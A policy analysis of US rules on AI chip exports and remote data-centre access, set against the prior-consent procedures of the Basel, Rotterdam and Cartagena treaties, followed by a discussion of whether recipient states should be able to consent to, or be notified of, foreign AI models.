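That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 would reach the threshold.

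The threshold is far below what a company needs to train a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the abandoned 2025 control on model weights started to apply. A customer who stays under the threshold could still adapt an existing model or run a finished one for a modest number of users.

To prevent a customer from splitting a large order, the rule adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This is a sensible test for training, because chips in different buildings have to exchange data constantly to train one model together. It is less effective for running a finished model. A company could put a copy in each of ten unconnected data centres, rent 700 H200s in each and serve ten groups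 of users with 7,000 chips in total. The ten operators might not know about one another.

### When a data centre changes its customers

The rule still applies after the chips arrive. Suppose the cloud company in B buys 2,000 H200s to serve local hospitals and banks. Two years later business is poor, and it offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips have not moved, but the new use crosses the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data centre's owner or operator, or anyone else who makes the transfer, to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale, so the rule also binds a second-hand buyer.

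The American rule requires new permission for a change of use, while the Arms Trade Treaty only encourages reassessment. But the American rule relies on the person who profits from the change to report it.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat gives an operator that plans to expand a good reason to comply, because it will need more American chips. It gives much less reason to an operator that already has all the chips it wants, or one that was set up to serve a single Chinese customer for a few years and then close.

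Under a separate geographic control, BIS now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports on them. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, these reports are monthly. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send chips to a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor for Malaysian hospitals, but can send them to an American company next door without one if it files the reports.

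The background to Singapore's inclusion is American officials' suspicion that Megaspeed, a company based there, has passed on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. If the suspicion is right, Megaspeed diverted physical chips, which the licence for the five countries addresses more directly than the rule on remote access does.

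### Who carries the burden

The rule places almost all the duties on companies and on the United States as the supplier state. The chip seller must ask what the data centre will do, the data centre must find out who ultimately owns its customers, and BIS must decide on the applications. The rule requires nothing of recipient governments. However, BIS warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it lists possible penalties such as import restrictions and tighter licensing. This amounts to a duty on recipient states, but BIS does not say what they must do to meet it.

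Companies had started to react before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring partners that rent out its chips abroad to reserve 51% for non-Chinese customers. This private quota is crude, because a very large data centre could still rent almost half its chips to Chinese companies. Downing also put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million, which suggests how much a smuggler could earn.

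After the rule came out, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Some of that exposure may come from past projects, as Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made several contestable statements about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users had been lawful.

Putting the burden on companies has advantages. They hold the contracts and usage records, and BIS can impose duties on them because they need chips, without negotiating with anyone. An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, took the same approach inside China. It allowed some licensed chip sales there on condition that the buyer screened its remote users and kept out unauthorised ones. This approach has the same weakness as end-user certificates, because the seller relies on what the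 buyer says and a front company will give whatever answers are required.

### What Malaysia could add

Malaysia's response to the US AI chip rule shows that a recipient state can call for compliance but may depend on the exporter to explain what the rule requires. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said two days after BIS announced the rule that operators should comply. The rule depended on conduct in Malaysia, but the government was still asking Washington how the licences would work and how the rule treated data centre services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification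 on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements.

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or moves them through the country. Article 11 leaves this kind of measure to the importing state's choice. The permit requirement gives customs officers a legal reason to seize chips that leave without one. But smugglers will not apply for permits, so officers need another way to know which chips are in the country and who should have them.

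Sixteen months after the permit began, Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, reported that Malaysia's government would review chip shipments with the help of customs and other agencies. On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) explains that the authorities lacked proper records of the chips' customers and were struggling to enforce the American rules without them.

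Under the Arms Trade Treaty, Malaysia would have had a recognised way to ask Washington about chip exports. Article 8 lets an importing state request information about export licences for goods bound for its territory, and Article 7 requires the exporting state to provide appropriate information, subject to its own laws and policies. The treaty would not have solved the underlying lack of records, because it only encourages importers to keep them. Washington may not have had a full list of shipments either, since most chip shipments to Malaysia needed no American licence before November.

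A matching duty for recipient states could start with those records. State B would require a permit to import advanced chips in quantity, and the permit would list their serial numbers, the buyer and the building where they will be installed. State B would tell State A when the chips moved or changed hands, and State A would give State B the details of each licence in confidence. Malaysia knows where its approved data centres are, and the United States will now learn who is buying the chips, so each government has information the other needs.

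Inspectors could then check the hardware. The 95 servers that hold 758 H200s would fit in one room, and an official could compare serial numbers in a day. Malaysian officials can enter a building in Johor under Malaysian law, while American inspectors need Malaysia's cooperation. The United States already has some leverage to get it, because Washington may tighten restrictions on exports to companies whose governments prevent its checks, according to *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*, a law firm's summary from 2022.

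Counting chips would catch smuggling but not remote access, which leaves the chips where they should be. To detect remote access, State B would have to require data centres to identify the ultimate owners of large customers, record how much computing power each customer used and show the records to inspectors. Banks already run similar checks on their customers, so most governments have officials who know how to supervise this kind of work. The American threshold depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents, and the records would show both, though not what the customer was training.

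Whether a recipient state would do this work depends on whose policy it would be enforcing. States that stop arms from reaching a country under a Security Council embargo are applying a decision that binds them all. But the United States alone chose the countries listed in its rule, and China is Malaysia's largest trading partner. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. His acceptance therefore doesn't cover many of the data centres that Washington is most worried about.

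The United States has threatened Malaysia with penalties if it fails to prevent diversion but has offered little reward if it succeeds. American companies are exempt from the five-country licence if they file monthly reports. Washington could extend this exemption to any data centre that files the same reports with both governments and accepts Malaysian inspections. Malaysian companies would then get chips on the same terms as their American competitors, and the Malaysian government would have a reason to find out which operators were lying.

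## Prior informed consent under the Basel Convention

Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty, the Basel Convention makes an exporter wait for consent from the importing state and usually from every country on the route. Articles 4 and 6 set out the procedure, and a shipment of old batteries from Nigeria shows how it works.

In 2019 Closing the Loop, a Dutch social enterprise, and Hinckley Recycling, a Nigerian recycler, set out to send five tonnes of lithium-ion batteries from Nigeria to Belgium. *Practical Experiences with the Basel Convention*, a paper by PREVENT Waste Alliance and StEP, two networks of recyclers, manufacturers and researchers, describes the case. The consent procedure is the same whether waste goes from a rich country to a poor one or, as here, the other way.

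### From notification to disposal

Nigeria first had to consider whether the Basel Convention allowed it to export the batteries. Article 4 lets any state ban imports of hazardous waste, and other parties must then stop exporting that waste to it. Without such a ban, a state may export the waste only if it lacks the means to dispose of the waste soundly, if recyclers in the importing state need the waste as a raw material, or if the export meets other criteria the parties have agreed. Many poorer countries collect too few used batteries to justify a treatment plant, so export is often the only sound way to dispose of them.

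Under Article 6, the exporting state must notify the importing state in writing, or require the exporter to do so through the government office responsible for such shipments. The notification identifies the exporter, the recycler and the carriers, and gives the quantity and composition of the waste, the customs offices and the planned treatment. It must also clearly describe how the shipment would affect health and the environment.

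Belgium could consent, consent with conditions, refuse or ask for more information. The treaty sets no deadline for this reply, and the importing state's silence never counts as consent. Nigeria could not let the batteries leave until it had written confirmation that Belgium had consented and had confirmed a contract between the exporter and the recycler specifying environmentally sound management. Article 6 does not require either government to visit the recycling plant, so the contract is a written promise, much like an arms buyer's end-user certificate.

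Each party on the route must acknowledge the notification promptly and then has 60 days to reply. If it does not reply, the shipment cannot start, unless that party has told the others in advance that it does not require written consent. In that case, the exporting state may treat 60 days of silence as permission. Several West African countries had to approve the batteries' passage. Ivory Coast wanted different documents from those Nigeria had required. Another country demanded a paper copy of the movement document, which normally does not exist until the waste leaves.

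The movement document must accompany the waste from the start of its journey to its disposal, and everyone who takes charge of the waste must sign it. The company disposing of the waste must tell the exporter and the exporting government when the waste arrives, and again when disposal is complete. If they hear nothing, they must alert the importing state. The Arms Trade Treaty has no such requirement, so an arms exporter may never learn what happened to a delivery. The Basel rule's weakness is that it relies on the company paid for the disposal to confirm it.

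The approvals for the batteries took nine months, from June 2019 to March 2020. The voyage took four weeks.

A shipment is illegal traffic if it lacks notification or consent, if the exporter obtained consent by fraud, or if its papers do not materially match the cargo. The treaty can then require the exporting state to take the waste back.

### One consent for many shipments

The exporting state may let an exporter use a single general notification for repeated shipments over up to 12 months, if the other states involved agree in writing. The waste must have the same physical and chemical characteristics each time, go to the same disposer and pass through the same customs offices. The consenting states can ask for exact quantities or regular lists of the waste sent.

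A general notification still leaves exporters with a lot of work. Malta sends old refrigerators to Italy, and Cyprus sends used batteries to Belgium, because neither island has enough of this waste to support its own plant. PREVENT Waste Alliance and StEP report that a new permit takes six to eight months and a yearly renewal takes four to five, so an exporter has to apply for the next permit about seven months after the current one starts. A ship from Cyprus may call at eight to ten ports, and the authorities at each one have to agree.

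### Duties that remain after consent

Even if the importing state has consented, the exporting state must not allow a shipment if it has "reason to believe" that the waste will not be managed in an environmentally sound manner. The importing state must prevent the import on the same ground. Article 4 also prohibits the state where the waste was generated from ever transferring to the importing or transit states its obligation to require sound management.

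If consent were the only requirement, Guinea-Bissau's signature on the abandoned waste deal would have been enough for the shipments to go ahead. Article 4 would have required the exporting governments to stop the shipments if they had reason to believe that the country could not handle the waste, and Guinea-Bissau would have had to refuse them on the same grounds.

On paper, this is a stricter test than those in the Arms Trade Treaty. "Reason to believe" requires less evidence than knowledge, and a government cannot weigh the expected harm against some benefit to peace and security. But the Basel Convention does not say how hard the exporting state must look. An official who reads the contract and asks nothing further may never find a reason to believe that the waste will be mismanaged. The standard itself is also flexible, because which steps are "practicable" depends on the equipment and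 money available. The technical guidelines that the parties adopt for particular wastes help, but they are long and constantly revised.

### Extending consent to plastic and electronics

Before 2021, the Basel Convention did not require consent for most plastic waste. According to the secretariat's guidance, the requirement covered plastic only if it was hazardous or came from households. In 2018 China, which had been the main buyer, closed its market to most foreign plastic waste, and exporters turned to Malaysia, Turkey, Indonesia and Vietnam. In May 2019 the parties agreed to require consent for all plastic waste unless it meets the conditions of an exemption known as B3011, and the change took effect on 1 January 2021. Exempt plastic must be almost free of contamination and on its way to environmentally sound recycling. It must also consist almost entirely of a single listed type, or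 of a mixture of three common plastics that the recycler will process separately.

In June 2022, the parties agreed to extend the consent requirement from hazardous electronic waste to all electronic waste. Ghana and Switzerland had proposed the change in 2020 because exporters could pass off hazardous loads as harmless. According to the Basel Convention secretariat, the change took effect on 1 January 2025 and binds every party that did not formally reject it by then. Clean metals and plastics that a recycler has separated from old electronics can still move without consent if they are on the treaty's non-hazardous list.

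The change added a lot of paperwork to a trade that had moved quickly. In 2021, a load of non-hazardous electronic waste went from Georgia to a treatment plant in France in five weeks and cost $2,600 in total. A similar load would now normally need written consent from France and the countries on the route. ICM's *Headaches over pre notification*, a report from an electronics recycling congress held soon after the change, describes recyclers' fears that practices would be unworkable, enforcement would be weak, and small countries and islands would suffer the most.

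Evidence on whether the plastic rules changed the trade is mixed. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits after Basel Convention* compared trade among 21 countries in 2019–2020 and 2021–2022. The share traded among EU members and other countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, rose by 12 percentage points to 71%. This shift increased the climate benefits of the trade by an estimated 2%. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rules from those of the pandemic or import bans by individual countries. The shift also did not continue steadily, as OECD members' exports of plastic waste to non-members rose by 15% in 2023, from 1.47 to 1.69 million tonnes (OECD, 2025).

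By 2025 the European Union was exporting 1.5 million tonnes of plastic waste a year, half of it to countries outside the OECD, according to Euronews (2026). Basel Action Network's *Monthly Data* shows EU shipments to non-OECD countries falling from an average of 61,700 tonnes a month in 2025 to 22,643 in July 2026. Shipments to Turkey, an OECD member, fell from 42,790 tonnes a month to 1,145. Exports probably fell because the EU had recently tightened its own rules on waste exports. But two months of low figures cannot show whether governments are refusing the waste or exporters are still waiting for replies.

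### Delays, costs and missing replies

PREVENT Waste Alliance and StEP surveyed their members and contacts, who included exporting recyclers, importing plants and shipping agents. A new notification took from two months to five years. The most expensive cost €20,000 to process, although respondents said processing usually cost about as much as the freight. The paper does not report how many companies replied, and all of them had an interest in a faster procedure. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how bad the delays can get than of how long a typical application takes.

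Some of the delay comes from officials who have never handled such a case. The online system used by Nigeria's central bank accepted only exports with a positive value, so the exporters had to invent a price for batteries they were paying to get rid of. Most of the government agencies involved had only one person who understood the Basel procedure. Experience can shorten the process considerably. Reclite, a South African recycler that has worked with the same officials for years, gets approvals in two weeks to a month, or two to three months when neighbouring countries are involved.

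Financial guarantees are another cost. Importing and transit states can require insurance or a bond to cover a shipment that goes wrong, and officials tend to base the amount on the worst case. The highest guarantee in the survey was €150,000 per shipment. A recyclers' association estimated that guarantees tie up €1 billion in the EU, although companies or governments need to draw on them for only about one shipment in 10,000.

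Countries on the route cause some of the longest delays. The EU waste shipment correspondents' *Information on approaches by Member States on issues related to the transit* (2025) asked governments when they considered themselves transit states. Every coastal member state that answered said it was one if a ship carrying waste called at its port, even if the waste stayed on board. Spain and Lithuania also counted ships that only crossed their waters. Fees ranged from nothing to about €3,100 in Poland.

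The same survey found a gap in the rule on silence. Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden said that they never give written consent to transit but had not told the Basel secretariat that they do not require it. An exporting government that follows Article 6 strictly would have to wait for a document that these countries do not issue. Ireland avoids this by sending an email saying that the shipment may go ahead once the other authorities have agreed. France has told the secretariat that it does not require written consent, which is how the treaty's exception was meant to work.

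Shipping companies add to the problem because they often change a vessel's route after it has sailed. If the ship calls at a country that has not consented, a load that complied at departure can become illegal during the voyage. Some carriers refuse hazardous waste for this reason.

Recyclers have proposed that a transit state's silence should always count as consent, at least when the container stays on the ship. This seems reasonable, because the main risks during transit are an accident or an abandoned container, and a guarantee can cover both. The same rule for importing states would defeat the treaty's purpose, because the governments that are slowest to reply are often those with the fewest staff, and they most need protection from unwanted waste. It would be better for importing states to save time by approving the plant in advance. Under EU rules, Austria has to answer within seven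 days when waste is going to an approved plant.

The parties have been working on the procedure since June 2022. The Basel Convention's *Call for information* lists six areas where they adopted recommendations in 2025, including transit, financial guarantees and the capacity of national authorities. It asked governments to describe their own practice and lists replies from only 14 countries and the EU. Ripley (2026) reports in *Summary of the 15th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* that the African Group was still asking in June 2026 what counts as a missing reply and when silence means consent. Mexico wanted a website where governments could update their officials' contact details, which suggests that some notifications never reach the right official. The meeting broadly agreed to take the possible reforms one step at a time and asked for an updated report for the next full conference.

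### Avoiding consent altogether

An exporter can avoid the delay by not calling the cargo waste. National laws differ on what counts as waste, so a broken laptop sent for repair may be waste in one country and a used laptop in another. According to *Basel Convention tightens controls on global WEEE trade*, the campaign group Basel Action Network regards this as the main loophole left by the electronic waste changes. The group says that 22 developing countries asked for more work on the boundary between waste and used goods at the meeting that adopted the changes. Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in keeping repair easy, and a customs officer cannot tell from the outside of a container whether its contents will be repaired.

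The United Nations University's *Person in the Port Project* (2017) recorded imports of used electronics at the ports of Lagos in 2015 and 2016. About 60,000 tonnes arrived each year, much of it packed inside used cars. At least 19% of the devices tested did not work, which shows how often imported "used goods" are really waste. For *Holes in the Circular Economy*, Basel Action Network hid GPS trackers in 314 old computers, printers and monitors in ten EU countries. It followed 19 of them abroad, 11 of which went to developing countries. The trackers show that most old electronics never leave Europe, but even a small share of Europe's electronic waste is a large amount for the countries that receive it.

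Exporters can avoid the consent requirement for plastic waste by declaring a dirty load as clean. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2026 EIA Submission to Basel Convention Secretariat* (2026) argues that the B3011 exemption, which covers plastic "almost free from contamination", has become the main route for plastic waste exports. The treaty sets no numerical limit for contamination, and officials usually check by reading the paperwork or looking at the load. The agency, a campaign group, obtained records from British, Dutch and Irish regulators and reports that 56% of shipments lacked proper notification or consent and 41% were misdeclared. These appear to be shares of the illegal shipments that regulators caught, so they show how exporters break the rules but not how often. The group wants the parties to delete the exemption so that all plastic waste needs consent.

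Reported trade is consistent with its argument but does not prove it. The OECD notes that its members reported 17,193 tonnes of plastic waste trade under the consent procedure in 2021, equal to about 0.3% of the 5.2 million tonnes of plastic waste exports that UN trade statistics recorded from the same countries. Much of the rest may have been clean plastic that qualified for the exemption, and 2021 was the first year of the new rules, but it seems unlikely that so little of the trade was mixed or dirty.

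Exporters who ship waste illegally are unlikely to be caught. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites a UN estimate that customs officers physically inspect about 2% of sea containers, and only some of those inspections concern waste. Honest exporters attract attention by filling in the forms. In 2019 a shipment from Swaziland (now Eswatini) to Reclite had its permits, but South African customs officers did not recognise the procedure, and the companies gave up because of the cost of waiting at the border. A year earlier, broken solar panels from Botswana had reached Reclite without any Basel papers.

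Delays in granting consent can also encourage the evasion that consent is meant to prevent. PREVENT Waste Alliance and StEP describe recyclers in poorer countries who cannot get an answer and must then store the waste at their own expense, stop collecting it or send it abroad under a false description. Requiring consent for more kinds of waste without giving officials the staff to process applications makes false descriptions more tempting. Some importing governments have decided it is easier to refuse everything. At the June 2026 meeting, Malaysia reported that it had banned all imports and transit of electronic waste. A ban spares officials from judging each application, but they still have to find falsely described shipments.

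### Consent to a chemical or an organism

Two other treaties also require prior consent, but much less often. The Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998, covers listed pesticides and industrial chemicals that countries have banned or severely restricted for health or environmental reasons. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds.

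Under the Rotterdam Convention, an importing state makes one standing decision about each listed chemical. The secretariat sends every party a document on the chemical's risks, and each party has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on certain conditions. It can send an interim response while it decides. The secretariat circulates the responses every six months, and exporting states must make their companies comply with them. A country that refuses a chemical must stop importing it from every source and stop making it for domestic use. This rule prevents governments from using the treaty to protect their own manufacturers. The Basel Convention has no such rule, so a state can refuse foreign waste while continuing to process its own.

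If an importing state gives no decision on a chemical under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters generally may not ship the chemical there for a year. They may ship it sooner if it is already registered there, if the country has previously used or imported it without banning it, or if the exporter obtains explicit consent. According to the Council of the EU, EU law requires exporters of certain dangerous chemicals to obtain the importing country's explicit consent unless that country has already agreed to imports under the Rotterdam Convention.

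The Cartagena Protocol's procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of a particular organism that the importer intends to release into the environment, for example by planting it. The importing state must acknowledge the notification within 90 days and decide within 270, not counting time spent waiting for further information from the exporter. Missing either deadline does not amount to consent. The decision must rest on a risk assessment, which the importing state can make the exporter carry out or pay for. The state can change its decision if new scientific evidence appears. Grain for food, animal feed or processing follows a simpler procedure.

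| | Basel Convention | Rotterdam Convention | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the importing state decides on | One shipment, or up to a year of similar shipments | A listed chemical, whoever exports it | An organism for release, before its first shipment |
| Deadline for the importing state | None | Nine months | 270 days |
| If it does not decide | The shipment cannot start | Exports stop for a year, with exceptions | There is no consent |
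| Notifications needed for monthly shipments over five years | 60, or 5 with general notifications | None under the standing decision | Normally one |

These differences largely reflect what each treaty covers. A pesticide has the same active ingredient whichever company makes it, so a government can assess it once and apply the decision to every exporter. A modified seed can reproduce after its release, so the first decision is the most important and possibly the only one that matters. Waste varies from one load to the next, and its danger depends heavily on the facility that receives it. A single decision saves work only if later imports match what the government assessed, so Basel's repeated applications serve a purpose even though they are slow.

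## Whether receiving states could consent to AI services and models

Under a rule like the Basel Convention's, the developer in State A could not serve the bank in State B, or send weights to the cloud company there, until B agreed in writing. The argument for giving B this power is that AI supplied from abroad can harm people in B, that the developer has information B's government lacks, and that B is entitled to decide what risks enter its territory. All three premises are at least partly true, but they support informing B about a model more strongly than they support letting B refuse it.

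### The argument for consent

Waste mostly harms people near the dump site, so an importing state can speak for most of those at risk. Similarly, if the bank uses the model to screen loan applications, a flaw in the model could wrongly deny credit to people in B, and B's government answers to them. But much of the harm that worries governments could fall elsewhere, as it did when spies used Anthropic's coding agent. B might consent to a model that someone in B then uses against a hospital in another country, whose government had no say.

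A defender of consent can reply that B need only decide about harms at home, while A's export assessment deals with attacks on other countries. The premise then holds, but consent would cover only matters such as lending, privacy and children's use of chatbots, not most of the cyber risk that led the United States to control a model in June 2026.

The premise about information is stronger. A developer knows how it trained the model, how the model behaves without safeguards and what went wrong in internal tests. B is better placed than the port officials at Koko were, because anyone with an account can question a hosted model for as long as they like, and even the developer does not know everything the model can do. But an account gives access only to the finished product, so B needs the developer's cooperation to learn what the model can do without its safeguards. The developer may in turn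 need permission from its own government.

Britain ran into this problem in September 2026. Its AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and leading developers had voluntarily given it access to theirs before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not share its Mythos 5.1 model. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British government announced on 12 October that early access would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

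The rules behind the American request were also secret. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If Britain can lose the chance to examine new models at another government's request, most countries can expect to see even less. But Britain wanted to examine the models, not to keep them out, so a duty on State A to pass on test results would have met its need without giving anyone a veto.

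States are clearly entitled to refuse hazardous waste. The Basel Convention's preamble recognises every state's sovereign right to ban foreign hazardous waste from its territory, and an importing state need not give a reason for refusing a shipment. But a model's answers are more like information than waste. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers", and a government that refuses a chatbot may be protecting itself rather than its residents.

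Governments can reply that the Covenant allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security, public health or the rights of others. They already license foreign banks and medicines on such grounds. This seems right, but B's entitlement to refuse AI then depends on its reasons. B could defend refusing a loan-screening model that discriminates by ethnicity much more easily than refusing a chatbot that criticises B's president.

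### How states already control foreign AI services

Even if all three premises hold, a consent treaty has to improve on what B can do under its own laws. China, Italy and South Korea have all restricted AI services, using different legal tools.

China comes closest to requiring prior consent. Its rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research bodies that use the technology without offering it to the public (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated in AGORA, a collection of AI laws). If B had the same rules, the bank's staff could use the model freely, but a chatbot for the bank's customers might need approval.

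In China, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the authorities, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 435 applications or functions registered by the end of 2025, on top of more than 700 national filings. Digital Policy Alert lists 48 more filings for January and February 2026 and 72 for March and April. China can therefore process many AI services, but it has a large internet regulator with local offices to do the work.

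The Chinese rules do not explicitly forbid companies or consumers from using services based abroad, according to a legal commentary in the Open Legal Blog Archive (2023). But PwC explains that Article 20 lets the internet regulator call on other authorities to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law. The regulator does enforce its AI rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. It is harder to tell how much the rules keep out the leading American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China anyway.

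Italy acted against ChatGPT after the service had become popular. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. Citing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, it objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check, more information for users about their data, and a way for them to object to its use in training. One national regulator got a foreign company to change its AI product in about four weeks without a treaty.

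The Garante had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

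South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach under the Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025 on the regulator's recommendation, and acknowledged that it had not fully considered Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

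These cases show that a recipient state can refuse a hosted service, at least when the provider cooperates or depends on an app store that cooperates. But the Italian and Korean regulators acted only after people had started using the services, and privacy law gave them no power to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Anyone in either country could also still download and run DeepSeek's published weights.

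A treaty could require the supplier state to help the recipient state control access to a service. Under a rule like Basel's, China would have had to stop DeepSeek from serving Italians until Italy agreed, and DeepSeek could not have claimed that Italian rules did not apply to it. A treaty could also give the recipient state information before people start using a service. Both would help a government that wants to keep an AI service or model out.

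### The fear of losing access

In June 2026, most governments complained that they could not get enough AI. When the American export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, governments that had access or had been seeking it objected to being shut out. By contrast, a waste importer that receives no incinerator ash may lose a fee, but its hospitals and banks work as before.

European Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco a few weeks earlier to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Quartz. Two days after the order, a Commission spokesman said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief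 says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

Britain asked for an exemption, but the White House rejected the request. A source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* had given it "zero chance". At a G7 summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). French President Macron said, "We won't buy any models" from companies whose services could disappear overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the lesson was to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

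None of these statements was a request for a right to refuse American AI. Macron threatened not to buy it, but he also wanted more reliable access to it. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), he led talks on supplying advanced models through "trusted partners". The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reported that officials from several G7 countries had already raised the idea with the American commerce secretary.

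Some of the alarm was probably excessive. The legal scholar Christakis argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, and Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available throughout. But the bank in B would have lost the model whether or not anyone in Washington had considered B. Fortune (2026) found that European businesses were unsettled because a foreign government could cut off a system they used every day, without warning or appeal.

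A duty to give notice before withdrawal would address that complaint more directly than a right to refuse. State A might have to give B thirty days' notice before cutting off a hosted model, with reasons and a way to object. The bank could use the time to test another model and move its software to it. The duty would also have to cover customers who buy access through another company. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies using Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as its direct customers, and usually had no contractual remedy.

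A supplier state will reasonably object to giving thirty days' notice to a hostile intelligence service that is already using the model, and the United States would probably reject a notice period that covered every user. Instead, B could give A a list of its hospitals, banks and network defenders, which A could check before any crisis. In an emergency, A would cut off everyone else at once and let the listed organisations keep access for thirty days. In June the United States exempted some American organisations, but only two weeks after the order.

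Notice would not make B independent. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They conclude that assurances about such a service are never fully credible. Replacing such a service also takes years. A European Commission proposal made shortly before the cut-off aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Thirty days is enough to switch suppliers if another supplier is willing and has a good enough model.

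Even so, most recipient states would gain more from notice than from a right to refuse. Italy and South Korea could already restrict DeepSeek under their own laws, but no law entitled Britain or the EU to any warning in June. A right to refuse is more useful to a state that faces an uncooperative provider or wants to stop weights from reaching a company on its territory.

### Three ways to ask for consent

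A consent rule for AI could follow one of three treaties. The Basel Convention requires the importing state's consent to each shipment, the Rotterdam Convention has the state record one standing decision on each chemical, and the Cartagena Protocol requires consent before the first shipment of a modified organism. The table applies each design to the developer in A, the bank and the cloud company in B.

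| | Consent per shipment | Standing decision per model | Consent on first supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notifies B | The developer, through State A, before each contract | A treaty secretariat, which sends A's file on the model to every member state | The developer, through State A, before anyone in B first receives the model |
| What the notice contains | The customer, its intended use, the model version, the route and where the data will go | Test results with and without safeguards, known incidents, and the routes on offer | The same test results, and an assessment of risks particular to B, such as how safeguards perform in its languages |
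| What an update triggers | A new notice for each contract | A new decision if the update adds a listed dangerous capability or weakens safeguards; otherwise, an entry in the file | Notice only, unless the update breaks a condition that B set |
| What silence means | No supply | No supply for a fixed period, with exceptions for models already in use | No supply, even after B's deadline has passed |

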